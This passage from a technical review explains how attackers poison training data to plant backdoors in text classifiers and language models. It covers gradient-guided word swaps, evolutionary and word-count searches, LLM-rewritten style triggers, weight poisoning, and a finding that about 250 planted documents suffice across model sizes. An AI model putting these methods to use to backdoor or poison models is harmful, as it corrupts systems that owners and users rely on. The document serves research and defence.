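Here x is the planted text, w is the model's current weights, T is the training loss and η is the step size. The attacker then tests the new weights w′ on a set of attack sentences, such as negative sentences about James Bond with a positive label. Let A be the loss on these sentences, which he wants to make as small as possible. The gradient he needs is

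dA/dx = −η (∇w A)ᵀ (∇x∇w T)

This is the formula for full training from the theory section, with the step size η in place of H⁻¹. The attacker no longer has to invert H or retrain the model after every change. But without H⁻¹, the formula leaves out how the other training examples would counteract the planted text during the rest of training.

A small training step on the planted text lowers A by about η times the dot product of two gradients, the gradient of the planted text's training loss and the gradient of A. So a good planted text moves the weights in the same direction as training on the attack sentences would. It can do this without containing "James Bond", because all texts pass through the same layers of a neural network, and training on one text can change how the model classifies another that shares no words with it. In a bag-of-words model, a planted text can't directly change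 the weight of a word it doesn't contain.

The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights or which other examples will be in the same training batch. Wallace and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over different random batches and over several clean models trained from different random seeds and stopped at different points. They assumed the attacker could guess the victim's architecture.

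They started each planted text from a sentence that contained the trigger phrase and replaced one token at a time. For each position, they used the first-order score to pick 50 candidates, then put each one in the text, took the single training step and measured A. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this takes 50 trials per position instead of 30,000. The trials correct errors in the first-order score, but the method still relies on one training step being a good guide to the whole of training. They continued the search until none of the trigger phrase's tokens remained.

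### Making "James Bond" positive

Wallace and colleagues tested the attack on RoBERTa Base, a transformer similar to BERT, which they fine-tuned on the 67,439-entry version of SST-2. One of their triggers was "James Bond: No Time to Die". They wrote 50 negative sentences about the film by hand to guide the search, and built a separate test set by putting the title into 100 negative sentences from the validation data. They counted the attack as successful on a test sentence if the poisoned model classified it as positive.

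With 50 planted sentences that did not contain the title, the attack succeeded 49% of the time. Accuracy on the ordinary validation data fell by at most 0.1 points, from 94.8% to 94.7%, so an owner who checked only overall accuracy would not notice the attack. The 50 sentences made up 0.07% of all entries, but were equal to about 0.7% of the number of whole sentences.

The 49% comes from one trigger and 100 test sentences, so chance alone could shift it by about ten points either way. Judging by its usual error rate, a clean model would probably also misclassify about five of the sentences. The attack also worked on the other two triggers, "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor", but its success rate varied.

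The attacker and the victim also start from the same published RoBERTa weights. The victim fine-tunes with different random seeds, but the shared starting point probably helps the attacker predict how a planted text will change the model.

### What concealment costs

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues planted the 50 handwritten sentences unchanged, each containing the title and labeled positive. This attack succeeded on all 100 test sentences, and did equally well for the other two triggers. Removing the title therefore cut the success rate by about half. The comparison probably understates the effect of removing the title, because the simpler attack had already reached the maximum success rate and might have needed fewer than 50 sentences to match the concealed one.

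In their machine translation experiment, they wanted a German–English system to translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". More than 30 planted examples containing the phrases were enough for consistent 100% success. When they removed the phrases but relaxed the rules to let "coffee" stay, 150 examples, including repeats, raised the success rate to only a little over 40%. Concealment therefore took about five times as many examples and achieved less than half the success rate. They also fine-tuned a language model on Reddit comments, and 150 concealed examples made nearly 20% of what it wrote about the iPhone negative.

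The simpler attack needed no gradients, because the attacker wrote sentences containing the trigger phrase and gave them false labels. The discreteness of words therefore did little to stop this attack in these experiments. The attacker needed gradients only to keep the trigger out of the planted sentences, so that an owner who searched the training data for "James Bond" would not find them.

Anyone who reads the planted sentences is likely to be suspicious. One, labeled positive, is "the problem is that j youth delicious; a stagger to extent lacks focus". It is broken English, and the parts that make sense are negative. A person labeling the data would probably mark it negative or discard it, so the attacker has to control the labels. Wallace and colleagues tested filters that look for such sentences, with mixed results.

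The study also does not measure how much the gradient contributed to the 49%. It compares the attack only with a clean model and with sentences that name the film. It does not test replacing the title with random words, or with related ones such as "the new spy film".

### Mixtures of words

An attacker can optimise a mixture of words instead of ranking swaps, and choose a single word at the end. For each position in the text, he keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. He gives the model the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these shares. Because the scores can change by any amount, he can use the gradient to adjust them, as he would adjust the pixels of an image.

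This relaxation can give a low loss to mixtures that no real word resembles. Suppose the only available words have embeddings 0 and 3, and the attacker wants to minimise (e − 1.4)², as in the earlier example. A mixture of 53% of the first word and 47% of the second has a loss of almost zero. If the attacker then draws a word at random according to these shares, the loss is 1.96 or 2.56, and 2.24 on average. Always using the first word would give a lower loss of 1.96.

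The Gumbel-softmax method reduces this problem by adding random noise to the scores and dividing them by a number called the temperature before converting them into shares. At a low temperature, nearly all of the weight usually falls on one token, which varies with the noise, so the attacker optimises over inputs that are already close to real text. But if the temperature is too low, the gradients become erratic. A straight-through estimate instead gives the model the single top-scoring token but calculates the gradient as if the input had been the mixture. The loss is then calculated on real text, but the gradient is only approximate.

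Converting tokens to text and back can also change them. If the optimiser selects "un" followed by "happy", the victim's software may tokenise the resulting text as the single token "unhappy", which has a different embedding.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used Gumbel-softmax to poison language models during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone had trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt of random tokens and a secret response, and kept this pair out of the training data. They then optimised planted texts so that the gradient from training on them pointed in the same direction as the gradient from training on the pair. One-step unrolling rewards the same alignment.

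They then trained new models from scratch on the poisoned data and checked whether the secret response was among each model's most likely continuations of the secret prompt. With four one-token secrets and a model of 360 million parameters, the probability of a clean model doing as well by chance was as low as 10⁻¹⁴. This is roughly the probability if all four tokens were among the model's top 20 predictions, out of a vocabulary of about 49,000. The planted tokens made up 0.003% of the training data. With a model of 1.4 billion parameters and longer secrets, the probability fell to 10⁻⁵⁵.

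These tiny probabilities show that the owner can detect the poisoning. Detection is easier than making a model give a wrong answer, because a secret token counts even if it is only the model's twentieth guess. Planting the secret openly was more effective, as it was with "James Bond". The results come from finished texts, so they include any loss from converting to real tokens, but they don't show how large that loss was.

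The planted texts were again easy to detect. One begins "In leveledbecca, firewood", and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated them all as low quality. The attacker also has to train their own language model and know the victim's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

### The same method on images and text

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested one method on images and text. They used an approximation to H⁻¹ to find the training examples with the most influence on a chosen behaviour, then edited those examples instead of adding new ones. For images, they edited 100 of 45,000 training pictures to make a classifier misclassify one test picture. The probability of the attacker's chosen label rose in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which the model ranked that label first increased from 10% to 37%.

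The results for text were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues edited tokens in a small language model's training stories to make it favour one animal word over another. The edits changed the probabilities and occasionally the predicted word. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that the method changes behaviour reliably only on images, and that its effect on language models shrinks with longer training.

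Another of their experiments suggests that discreteness isn't the whole explanation. They trained a small transformer to encrypt text with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. During training, they added continuous changes directly to the embeddings, which an attacker could not do by editing text. In the example they show, the attack made the wrong shift more likely, but the model still gave the right one a high probability. They concluded that the method mainly strengthens tendencies a model already has. Their estimates of influence were also less accurate for the language model than for the image classifier, and they edited a smaller share of the language model's data.

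### Gradients for whole texts

An attacker can also vary how much a whole text counts in training, as Koh and Liang did, which avoids differentiating with respect to words. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to calculate a gradient through many training steps. Its poisoning attack uses this gradient to adjust the planted examples directly, which requires continuous inputs. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gradient for text, but takes it with respect to the weight of each whole text in training.

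Thrush and colleagues use the result as a reward for a language model that paraphrases Wikipedia articles. This generator learns to write more paraphrases like the ones that would bring the trained model closer to the goal if they counted more in training. In one experiment, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases changed its weights so that part of them displayed a QR code. An attacker would need much less precise control to change a classifier's prediction, although they did not test that.

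Their results also suggest that calculating the gradient through only one training step weakens an attack. In a simpler version of the experiment, they tried to write the number 67 into the weights and calculated the gradient through 1, 8 or 96 training steps. Only 96 steps produced a perfect image. The attack failed when they calculated the gradient for plain gradient descent, but worked with Adam, a common training rule that adjusts the step size for each weight. Wallace and colleagues chose their words using a single step of plain gradient descent, so their 49% may understate what a gradient-guided attack can achieve.

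Token ranking is still in use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes using HotFlip to choose words that make a language model's written reasoning less useful for training another model.

### Text that teaches a model nothing

Token ranking can also help people protect their own writing. Writers may want their public posts to be useless to a company that trains a classifier on them without permission. Li and colleagues adapted an idea from *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), which added invisible noise to images so that models would learn nothing useful from them. This is clean-label poisoning, since the labels stay correct.

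Li and colleagues make each training example too easy to fit, whereas most poisoning attacks try to make the trained model do badly by planting examples that are hard to fit. They use the first-order score to find the single word swap that most reduces the training loss, train the model for a few steps on the altered texts, and then search for new swaps. Once the model can predict every label from the swapped words, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so the model stops learning from the rest of the text.

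In experiments on film reviews and news articles, swaps chosen with an untrained model worked better than those chosen with a model later in training. They worked better because the search had used completely different replacement words for each class, which in effect wrote the label into the text. In each class of the news data, five words accounted for at least 91% of the swaps.

The writer therefore no longer needed a gradient. Li and colleagues added "!" to the end of positive reviews and "@" to the end of negative ones, and BERT learned to rely on the symbols instead of the language. They also added the letter "a" to news articles, but only those in the "World" class. A model trained on these data classified 1.5% of ordinary "World" articles correctly, compared with 93% of articles in the other classes.

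The trick is much less useful to someone who controls only a small part of the training data. When Li and colleagues mixed marked reviews with ordinary ones, the marked reviews added little or nothing to accuracy but didn't lower it, because the model could still learn from the ordinary reviews.

The swaps often changed the meaning. In one review, the search replaced "lightness" with "commander-in-chief". Requiring closer synonyms made the edits less conspicuous; for example, "charming" became "lovely" instead of "award-winning". But this requirement also made it hard to make the text unlearnable.

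In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested these word swaps on newer language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on six datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and programming. The method of Li and colleagues lowered the average score by 1.9 percentage points compared with training on clean text, while adding five random tokens to the end of each text lowered it by 2.7 points. However, Li and colleagues designed their method for tasks with fixed answers or labels. Most of its effect on classifiers came from revealing the label, a shortcut that doesn't exist when the model has to write a solution or a program.

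Zhao and colleagues' own method lowered the average by 17.7 points, with drops ranging from 4 points on mathematics to 54 on school science questions. It uses a language model to rewrite the texts, fine-tunes a second model on each rewritten batch, and gives the first model a higher reward the worse the second performs. The rewritten text was also more fluent than the word swaps, and human and AI judges rated it almost as highly as the original.

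## Experiments that search for poisoned text without gradients

To search for poisoned text, an attacker needs a way to propose texts and a way to judge which are better, and neither requires a gradient. Training the victim's model on every proposal would take too long, so researchers have used scores that are faster to compute, such as the distance between a neural model's representations of two texts, or how often a word occurs under each label. Others have relied mainly on a program that writes the texts.

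### Evolutionary search

Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, tried to make a classifier misjudge one sentence chosen in advance. They call this a backdoor, but it is a targeted attack because it has no trigger and concerns a single text. Every planted sentence keeps its correct label.

BERT represents each text as a list of numbers, and a final layer classifies the text from that list. If a positive training sentence has almost the same numbers as a negative target sentence, a classifier that learns to label the first positive will probably label the second positive too. The attacker therefore searches for positive sentences whose numbers are as close as possible to the target's, using the squared distance between the two lists as the measure of fitness.

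The search starts from the 300 positive training sentences closest to the target and treats each of them in the same way:

1. Mutation. The program makes many copies of the sentence and replaces one word in each. It favours words whose removal brings the sentence closer to the target. A masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it, proposes 60 replacements, and the program uses the one that brings the sentence closest.
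2. Selection. The program measures the distance of every copy from the target and draws pairs of parents at random, with better odds for the closer ones.
3. Crossover. Each pair produces a new sentence, which takes every word from one parent or the other at random.
4. The program repeats selection and crossover for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the closest sentence it has seen.

Suppose one copy of "the film is warm and funny" has "movie" instead of "film", and another has "amusing" instead of "funny". Crossover can combine them into "the movie is warm and amusing", so the search can find pairs of changes that work well together. The search also limits how much a sentence's meaning and fluency may change.

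In one case the search turned "people are sick of books from crooks" into "people are sick of book from miscreants". This cut the sentence's distance to the target from 27.2 to 21.4, putting it closer than the nearest original training example, which was at 25.3.

On SST-2, about 40 planted sentences, or 0.6% of the training set, were enough for a 98.0% success rate over 300 attempts. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 92.3% to 89.7%, a larger drop than in the "James Bond" attack. Human annotators agreed with the labels of all the planted film-review sentences they checked. Three people also tried to pick out 40 planted sentences mixed with 160 ordinary ones. They scored 57 out of 100 on macro F1, which gives both groups equal weight. Calling every sentence ordinary would have scored 44.

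The attacker needs a copy of the training data, the exact target sentence and a stand-in BERT model, but he doesn't have to retrain anything during the search. He also had two advantages in the experiment that he might not have in practice. Gan and colleagues froze BERT's layers while training the victim model, so the numbers BERT computed for each text stayed the same. Fine-tuning the whole model would change those numbers, and the planted sentences might then no longer lie close to the target. The group also tuned the victim's learning rate to make the attack succeed, which someone who only supplies data can't do. All the victim models were versions of BERT, so the experiment didn't test whether the planted sentences would work on another kind of model.

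### Words that lean toward one label

Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, chose words by counting. For each word, their attack calculates a z-score, which measures how far the word's link to the attacker's label departs from chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

Here f is the number of training texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those texts with the attacker's label, and p₀ is the share of all training texts with that label. Suppose half of the reviews in a training set are positive, and "just" appears in 200 reviews, 90 of them positive. Its z-score is −1.4. If the attacker inserts the word into 60 more positive reviews, 150 of the 260 reviews that contain it are positive, and its z-score rises to 2.5. A classifier trained on these reviews may learn to associate "just" with praise.

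The attacker edits only texts that already have the target label. A masked language model proposes insertions and replacements, and the program discards those to which the model assigns a low probability or that change the sentence too much. The program can change up to 35% of the words in a text. For each word in the vocabulary, it calculates the highest z-score that the available edits could produce. It then makes the edits for the word with the highest score and repeats the process with the rest of the vocabulary.

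The program can find the best edits without searching every combination, of which there are far too many. For any one word, each edit that adds it to a positive text raises that word's z-score, so the best choice is to make every such edit. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was easy for the same reason.

The attacker uses the backdoor by adding the same words to a new text. For example, "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film", and no single word reveals the attack.

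With 1% of the SST-2 training set poisoned, BERT gave the attacker's label to 62.8% of the negative sentences he had edited. This figure includes any sentences that a clean classifier would also have misjudged after the same edits. The search needs no classifier, but it needs word counts for the whole training set. When the attacker could count words only in the texts he contributed, the success rate fell to 32.3%. Human readers rated the edited texts 0.78 out of 1 for keeping their original labels, so a labeler might well label some of them differently.

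The attack doesn't use a model, so it isn't specific to one. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, repeated it at a poisoning rate of 2%. On SST-2, it succeeded 62% of the time against BERT, 60% against the smaller DistilBERT and 43% against an LSTM.

### A simple model as a guide to a large one

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked language models of up to 11 billion parameters. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction, and developers often collect examples from outside contributors. The attacker wanted the model to classify any text that mentions James Bond as positive, even in tasks it had never trained on.

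In one experiment, researchers searched existing texts instead of writing new ones, after automatically replacing people's names with "James Bond". They chose the texts to plant by estimating which would work best on a linear model that counts words and short phrases. Under the usual gradient rule for such a model, a text labeled positive raises the trigger phrase's weight in proportion to x × (1 − p), where x is the phrase's count and p is the predicted probability of a positive label. A positive review that names James Bond three times but gets a probability of only 0.2 has a value of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, compared with 0.1 for an enthusiastic review that names him once and gets 0.9.

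The linear model was needed only for this reasoning. To get the probability p, the attacker runs each text once through an instruction-tuned model that he trained himself. The final score scales the count and the probability to the same range and subtracts one from the other. The method needs no access to the victim's weights and no trial training runs.

With 100 correctly labeled examples in a training set of about 5,000, the poisoned models misclassified 55.6% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond. The rate was 77.6% with 400 such examples and 92.8% with 100 falsely labeled ones. People wrote the planted texts, so they read normally apart from the odd repetition of a name. Many of the high-scoring texts had wrong labels in the original data, and Wan and colleagues had to remove these by hand to keep the attack clean-label.

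Selecting examples by score helped on only some tasks. In a test with false labels, random examples caused more misclassification than those selected by score on sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%), but less on toxic comments (37.7% against 70.7%). All the attacked models came from one family. The clean-label attack was much weaker on the smallest model, which has 770 million parameters and misclassified 24.8% of the texts.

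### Moving through a continuous space

An attacker can also avoid the gaps between words by working in a continuous space. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder, which consists of two networks, an encoder that turns a text into a point in such a space and a decoder that turns the point back into text. The attacker can move the point by any amount, and the decoder always returns whole words. Extra training objectives keep the space smooth, so that points between known texts also decode into readable text.

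The trigger is a direction in this space. For restaurant reviews, Chan and colleagues averaged the points of all training reviews that contain the word "waitress" and called the result δ. They then moved each review's point z toward it:

z′ = (z + λδ) / ‖z + λδ‖

The division keeps the point at distance 1 from the origin, and λ sets the strength of the trigger. In two dimensions, if z is (1, 0) and δ is (0, 1), a λ of 0.5 gives (0.89, 0.45), which is mostly the original review. A λ of 2, the usual setting in the experiments, gives (0.45, 0.89), which is mostly trigger.

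In the output, "Staff is great!" became "Our waitress was so very good!", but a second trigger, built from reviews with the word "Asian", turned praise for shrimp fajitas into "Food is good Thai fare." Human judges found 61% of the waitress texts and 29% of the Asian texts natural, compared with 96% of the originals.

Chan and colleagues rewrote positive reviews in this way and labeled them negative. With 1% of the training set poisoned, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (another transformer) each classified more than 80% of rewritten positive reviews as negative. Clean versions of the models did so less than 10% of the time. The same planted texts worked on all three models, though the attacker had used none of them to create the texts. The attacker needs enough similar text to train the autoencoder and has to control the labels, because the judges rated at least 98% of the rewritten reviews positive.

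What the classifiers learned is less clear. Many of the waitress texts contained the word "waitress", which an attacker could have typed by hand. The planted and test texts also came from the same autoencoder, so a classifier could have learned the autoencoder's style instead of the intended idea. But the attack got stronger as λ increased, which suggests that the trigger direction had some effect.

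### Text written by a language model

By 2023 an attacker could get fluent text by prompting a language model. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) used a writing style as the trigger. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite film reviews in the style of the Bible and make them mildly positive, then added the results to the training data with positive labels. To set off the backdoor, the attacker has a negative review rewritten in the same style. One rewrite reads "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance."

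An earlier attack had used the same styles with a model trained specifically to change the style of a text. With 69 planted reviews, or 1% of the SST-2 training set, the success rates against RoBERTa were:

| Style | Earlier style model | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 19.1% | 92.0% |
| Tweets | 11.7% | 26.1% |

The comparison holds the data, the victim model and the named style constant, so the choice of model that rewrites the reviews makes a large difference. The reason may be that GPT-3.5 rewrote much more freely, rather than that its grammar was better. Its biblical reviews had a similarity of 0.19 to the originals, compared with 0.69 for the earlier model. Part of that gap comes from the instruction to make every review positive, but a freer rewrite probably also gives a stronger style.

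Five graduate students who read samples of the planted texts gave the intended label to 98 of 100 biblical rewrites and all 100 tweets, compared with 97 of 100 original reviews. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did little better than chance even on the originals, so a real victim's labels may be less reliable than the students'. The attack is also very cheap. You et al. paid about $56 for roughly 146,000 rewrites, or about three cents for 69 reviews.

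This version needs no classifier and no search. An attacker who knows what type of model the victim uses can also train a clean model of that type, run all the rewrites through it, and plant the ones with the lowest predicted probability of being positive. This raised the success rate for the Bible style to 96.7% against RoBERTa, and the attack reached 96.1% against BERT and 99.3% against XLNet.

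A film review rewritten in biblical style is fluent but conspicuous. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) instead uses a single trait, such as informal language and internet slang. To find such traits, You and Lowd asked a language model to describe the style of texts from older attacks, then chose a trait that came up often. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on SST-2. Readers failed to spot 64% of its texts, compared with 54% for full tweet-style rewrites and 22% for texts with a fixed sentence inserted. The inserted sentence scored best on an automatic quality measure even though readers caught it most often, so such measures alone are weak evidence of stealth.

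Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BadApex*, searched for a better instruction instead of a better text. One copy of GPT-4 writes ten versions of a text and picks the best, and a second copy judges the result and revises the instruction. After five rounds, another language model uses the final instruction to write the planted texts. On SST-2 the attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time against BERT, and its texts averaged about 0.1 grammatical errors. Inserting rare words succeeded 100% of the time, but those texts averaged 2.4 errors. Both attacks used false labels and a poisoning rate of 20%, which is so high that strong and weak attacks are hard to tell apart.

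Attackers and defenders can both use language models for this kind of search. *BadLLM-TG*, a 2026 defence, uses one to generate possible triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes growing attention to backdoors in models that write text instead of classifying it.

### Choosing among whole texts

None of these groups compared its method with gradient ranking under the same conditions. Wan and colleagues describe the best gradient methods as effective but too computationally demanding for models of the size they attacked. The success rates also come from experiments with different poisoning rates, labeling rules and victim models. Most of the attacks let the trigger appear in the planted texts, whereas Wallace and colleagues removed it. The figures therefore can't establish whether an attacker does better with or without gradients.

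These experiments show that language models have changed what an attacker needs to search. When an attacker swaps individual words, most of the possible texts are nonsense, and the effect of one swap depends on the others. A language model can instead generate thousands of complete, readable texts, and the attacker can score each one with a single pass through a stand-in model. Thrush et al. and Zhao et al. went further and trained the language model itself, rewarding it for texts that had the desired effect on another model.

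The selection step works for the reason Wan and colleagues derived from their linear model. When a positive text looks negative, the classifier must rely on something else to label it positive, and it can use the trigger.

However, selection also works without fluent text. In You and colleagues' tests, it raised the success rate of a crude fixed sentence from 19% to 86%, a far greater gain than for the biblical rewrites. Kirci and Gursoy applied the same idea to four older triggers, on three datasets and four kinds of classifier. Planting each trigger in the texts that a stand-in model rated least likely to have the attacker's label, rather than in random texts, raised the average success rate from 42% to 68%. The best of the four triggers beat the word-counting attack of Gupta, Yan and Ren in all nine comparisons, and the average of the four beat it in six. Picking the best trigger after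 seeing the results favors the older methods, but using the average avoids that bias.

How well selection works depends on the stand-in model. When Kirci and Gursoy attacked RoBERTa on IMDB with a fixed sentence, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with texts chosen using BERT and 5% of the time with texts chosen using an LSTM. Texts chosen using one transformer generally worked well against another.

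Language models have mainly made it easier to get planted texts past a human reader without changing their labels, but the trigger must still differ from the rest of the data. When You and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts without naming a style, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on news articles but only 50% on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements written by a related model, GPT-3. As language models write more of the text that people collect for training, plain machine-written prose will probably become a weaker trigger, and attackers will have to use more distinctive styles, which readers can spot more easily.

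## Experiments with planted trigger phrases

An attacker who can write texts and choose their labels can plant a backdoor with almost any rare phrase, without having to search for one.

### Why a rare phrase is easy to learn

Suppose a training set has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews. An attacker adds 50 hostile reviews that all contain one chosen word, and labels them positive. The table shows how much this changes the word's raw score, depending on how common the word is in the genuine reviews. The score is calculated as in the "dessert was great" example.

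| Genuine positive reviews with the word | Genuine negative reviews with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A high score for one word may not be enough, because a hostile review also contains words that point to a negative label. Fitting all the model's weights together overcomes this problem. Suppose 50 planted reviews, labelled positive, contain both "teapot" and "dull", and 500 genuine negative reviews contain "dull" but not "teapot". The model gives all 550 a 0.1 probability of being positive. Under the gradient rule for a linear model, each planted review raises the weights of its words by 0.9 times the step size, and each genuine one lowers them by 0.1 times the step size. The weight of "dull" is raised by 45 step sizes and lowered by 50, so it barely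 changes, while the weight of "teapot" rises by 45. As training continues, "teapot" can come to outweigh everything else in the review.

The genuine hostile reviews therefore help the attacker. Without them, "dull" would rise as fast as "teapot", and the model could fit the planted reviews without learning anything specific to the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found this effect in language models and in a classifier of handwritten digits. They planted 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, among correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The trained classifier classified only 9.8% of new patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

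### Trigger sentences in film reviews

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, tested the attack on an LSTM trained on 10,000 IMDB reviews. They inserted a trigger sentence into negative reviews, labeled those reviews positive and added them to the training data. The shortest trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", and the longer ones extended it with details of the outing. The attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a small part of the training data.

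| Planted reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

The figures show the percentage of negative test reviews containing the trigger that the model classified as positive. A clean model misclassifies about 15% of ordinary reviews, so the backdoor probably didn't cause all of these errors. Accuracy on ordinary reviews never fell more than about one percentage point below the clean model's 84.5%.

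Dai and Chen put the trigger sentence at a random position in each planted review, even in the middle of another sentence. This trains the model to respond to the trigger anywhere, so the attacker can later place it where it reads naturally. Most of the trigger's words are common in film reviews, so the model must have learned either the combination or a rarer part of it, such as "3D". The experiment doesn't show which.

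### Triggers without fixed words

A trigger can also be a sentence structure. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a paraphrasing program to make sentences open with a subordinate clause. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". With 20% of the smaller SST-2 training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time against BERT. Attacks that instead inserted a rare letter string such as "cf" or "bb", or a fixed sentence, succeeded every time.

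They also tested six sentence structures as triggers to see whether rarer ones work better. The attack's success rate rose from 88.9% for a structure that 32% of the training sentences already had to 96.9% for one that only 0.01% had. The trend is consistent with the word counts above, but 88.9% is oddly high, since a trigger found in a third of genuine sentences should be weak. The classifier may also have learned other traces of the paraphrasing program, such as its stiff wording.

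Much the same group then used writing style as the trigger in *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the biblical-style attack that You and colleagues later improved with GPT-3.5. The original attack succeeded 94.7% of the time against BERT on SST-2. It went beyond pure data poisoning because the attacker also changed the training procedure, training the model to distinguish planted texts from genuine ones. Without that change, the attack still succeeded 92.2% of the time. You and colleagues reported 19% for the same style program in a harder test, with a poisoning rate of 1% and correct labels on the planted texts.

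Before the attack, the group measured how well BERT could learn to tell rewritten sentences from originals. BERT reached 94.7% accuracy for the biblical style and 78.4% for tweets, and the tweet-style backdoor was also much weaker, at 72.3%. A model has to recognise a trigger before it can connect it to a label, and a fixed phrase is about the easiest trigger to recognise.

Rare words, fixed phrases and the subordinate-clause structure are still standard triggers for testing defences. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, published in November 2026, tests its defence against all three, poisoning 10% of the texts outside the target class.

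### Altering the weights instead of the data

Many developers download a model such as BERT, which someone else has trained on a large body of text, and fine-tune it on their own labeled examples. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered an attacker who publishes an altered version of such a model. This also creates a backdoor, but it is not data poisoning because the victim's training data stay clean.

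An attacker who edits a model's weights directly can follow a gradient in small steps, because weights are continuous. He can give a token the embedding he wants, whereas an attacker who edits texts can only choose among tokens with existing embeddings. Kurita and colleagues took five rare strings, including "cf" and "bb", and replaced their embeddings with the average embedding of ten words strongly associated with the target label. Fine-tuning hardly changes these embeddings, because a token that never occurs in the training data gets no gradient.

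Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor by changing other weights. Let P be the loss on texts with the trigger and F the victim's fine-tuning loss. One fine-tuning step of size η changes P by about

−η ∇P · ∇F

If the dot product is negative, the step raises P and damages the backdoor. The attacker therefore minimises

P + λ max(0, −∇P · ∇F)

where λ sets how heavily he penalises weights at which the two gradients conflict. He usually doesn't have the victim's data, but he can estimate F from a similar dataset.

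On SST-2, the trigger made the poisoned model classify every negative test sentence as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. The attack worked even when the attacker had only IMDB, Yelp or Amazon reviews to prepare it with. But when the victim fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the success rate fell to between 50% and 63%.

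Spam filters were harder to attack. Kurita and colleagues inserted 30 trigger words into each Enron email, which averaged 328 words, and got 57.8% of the spam past a filter that still worked almost perfectly on ordinary mail. A cruder attack got 97.1% through but ruined the filter, which any owner would notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such strong and repeated signs of being spam that a trigger cannot easily outweigh them.

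It may be easier to make a filter block legitimate messages, since an attacker can get texts labeled as spam just by reporting them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on text-message filters in *SpamDam*, using a neural-network version of the focused attack on SpamBayes. The attacker reports spam that contains a pattern found in, say, a well-known organisation's messages, and the retrained filter then flags genuine messages with that pattern. With 1% of the spam poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 54% of the time and lowered the filter's overall accuracy by only 1.6 points. Untargeted poisoning had little effect by comparison, reducing the share of spam the filters caught by at most 1.6 points at poisoning rates below 5%.

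### How many examples a larger model needs

If a poisoning attack needs a fixed percentage of the training texts, a larger training set is safer, because the attacker has to plant more texts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attacks depend on this percentage. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each planted document contained a passage of genuine text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

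The attack worked with 250 planted documents on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed when only 100 documents were planted.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

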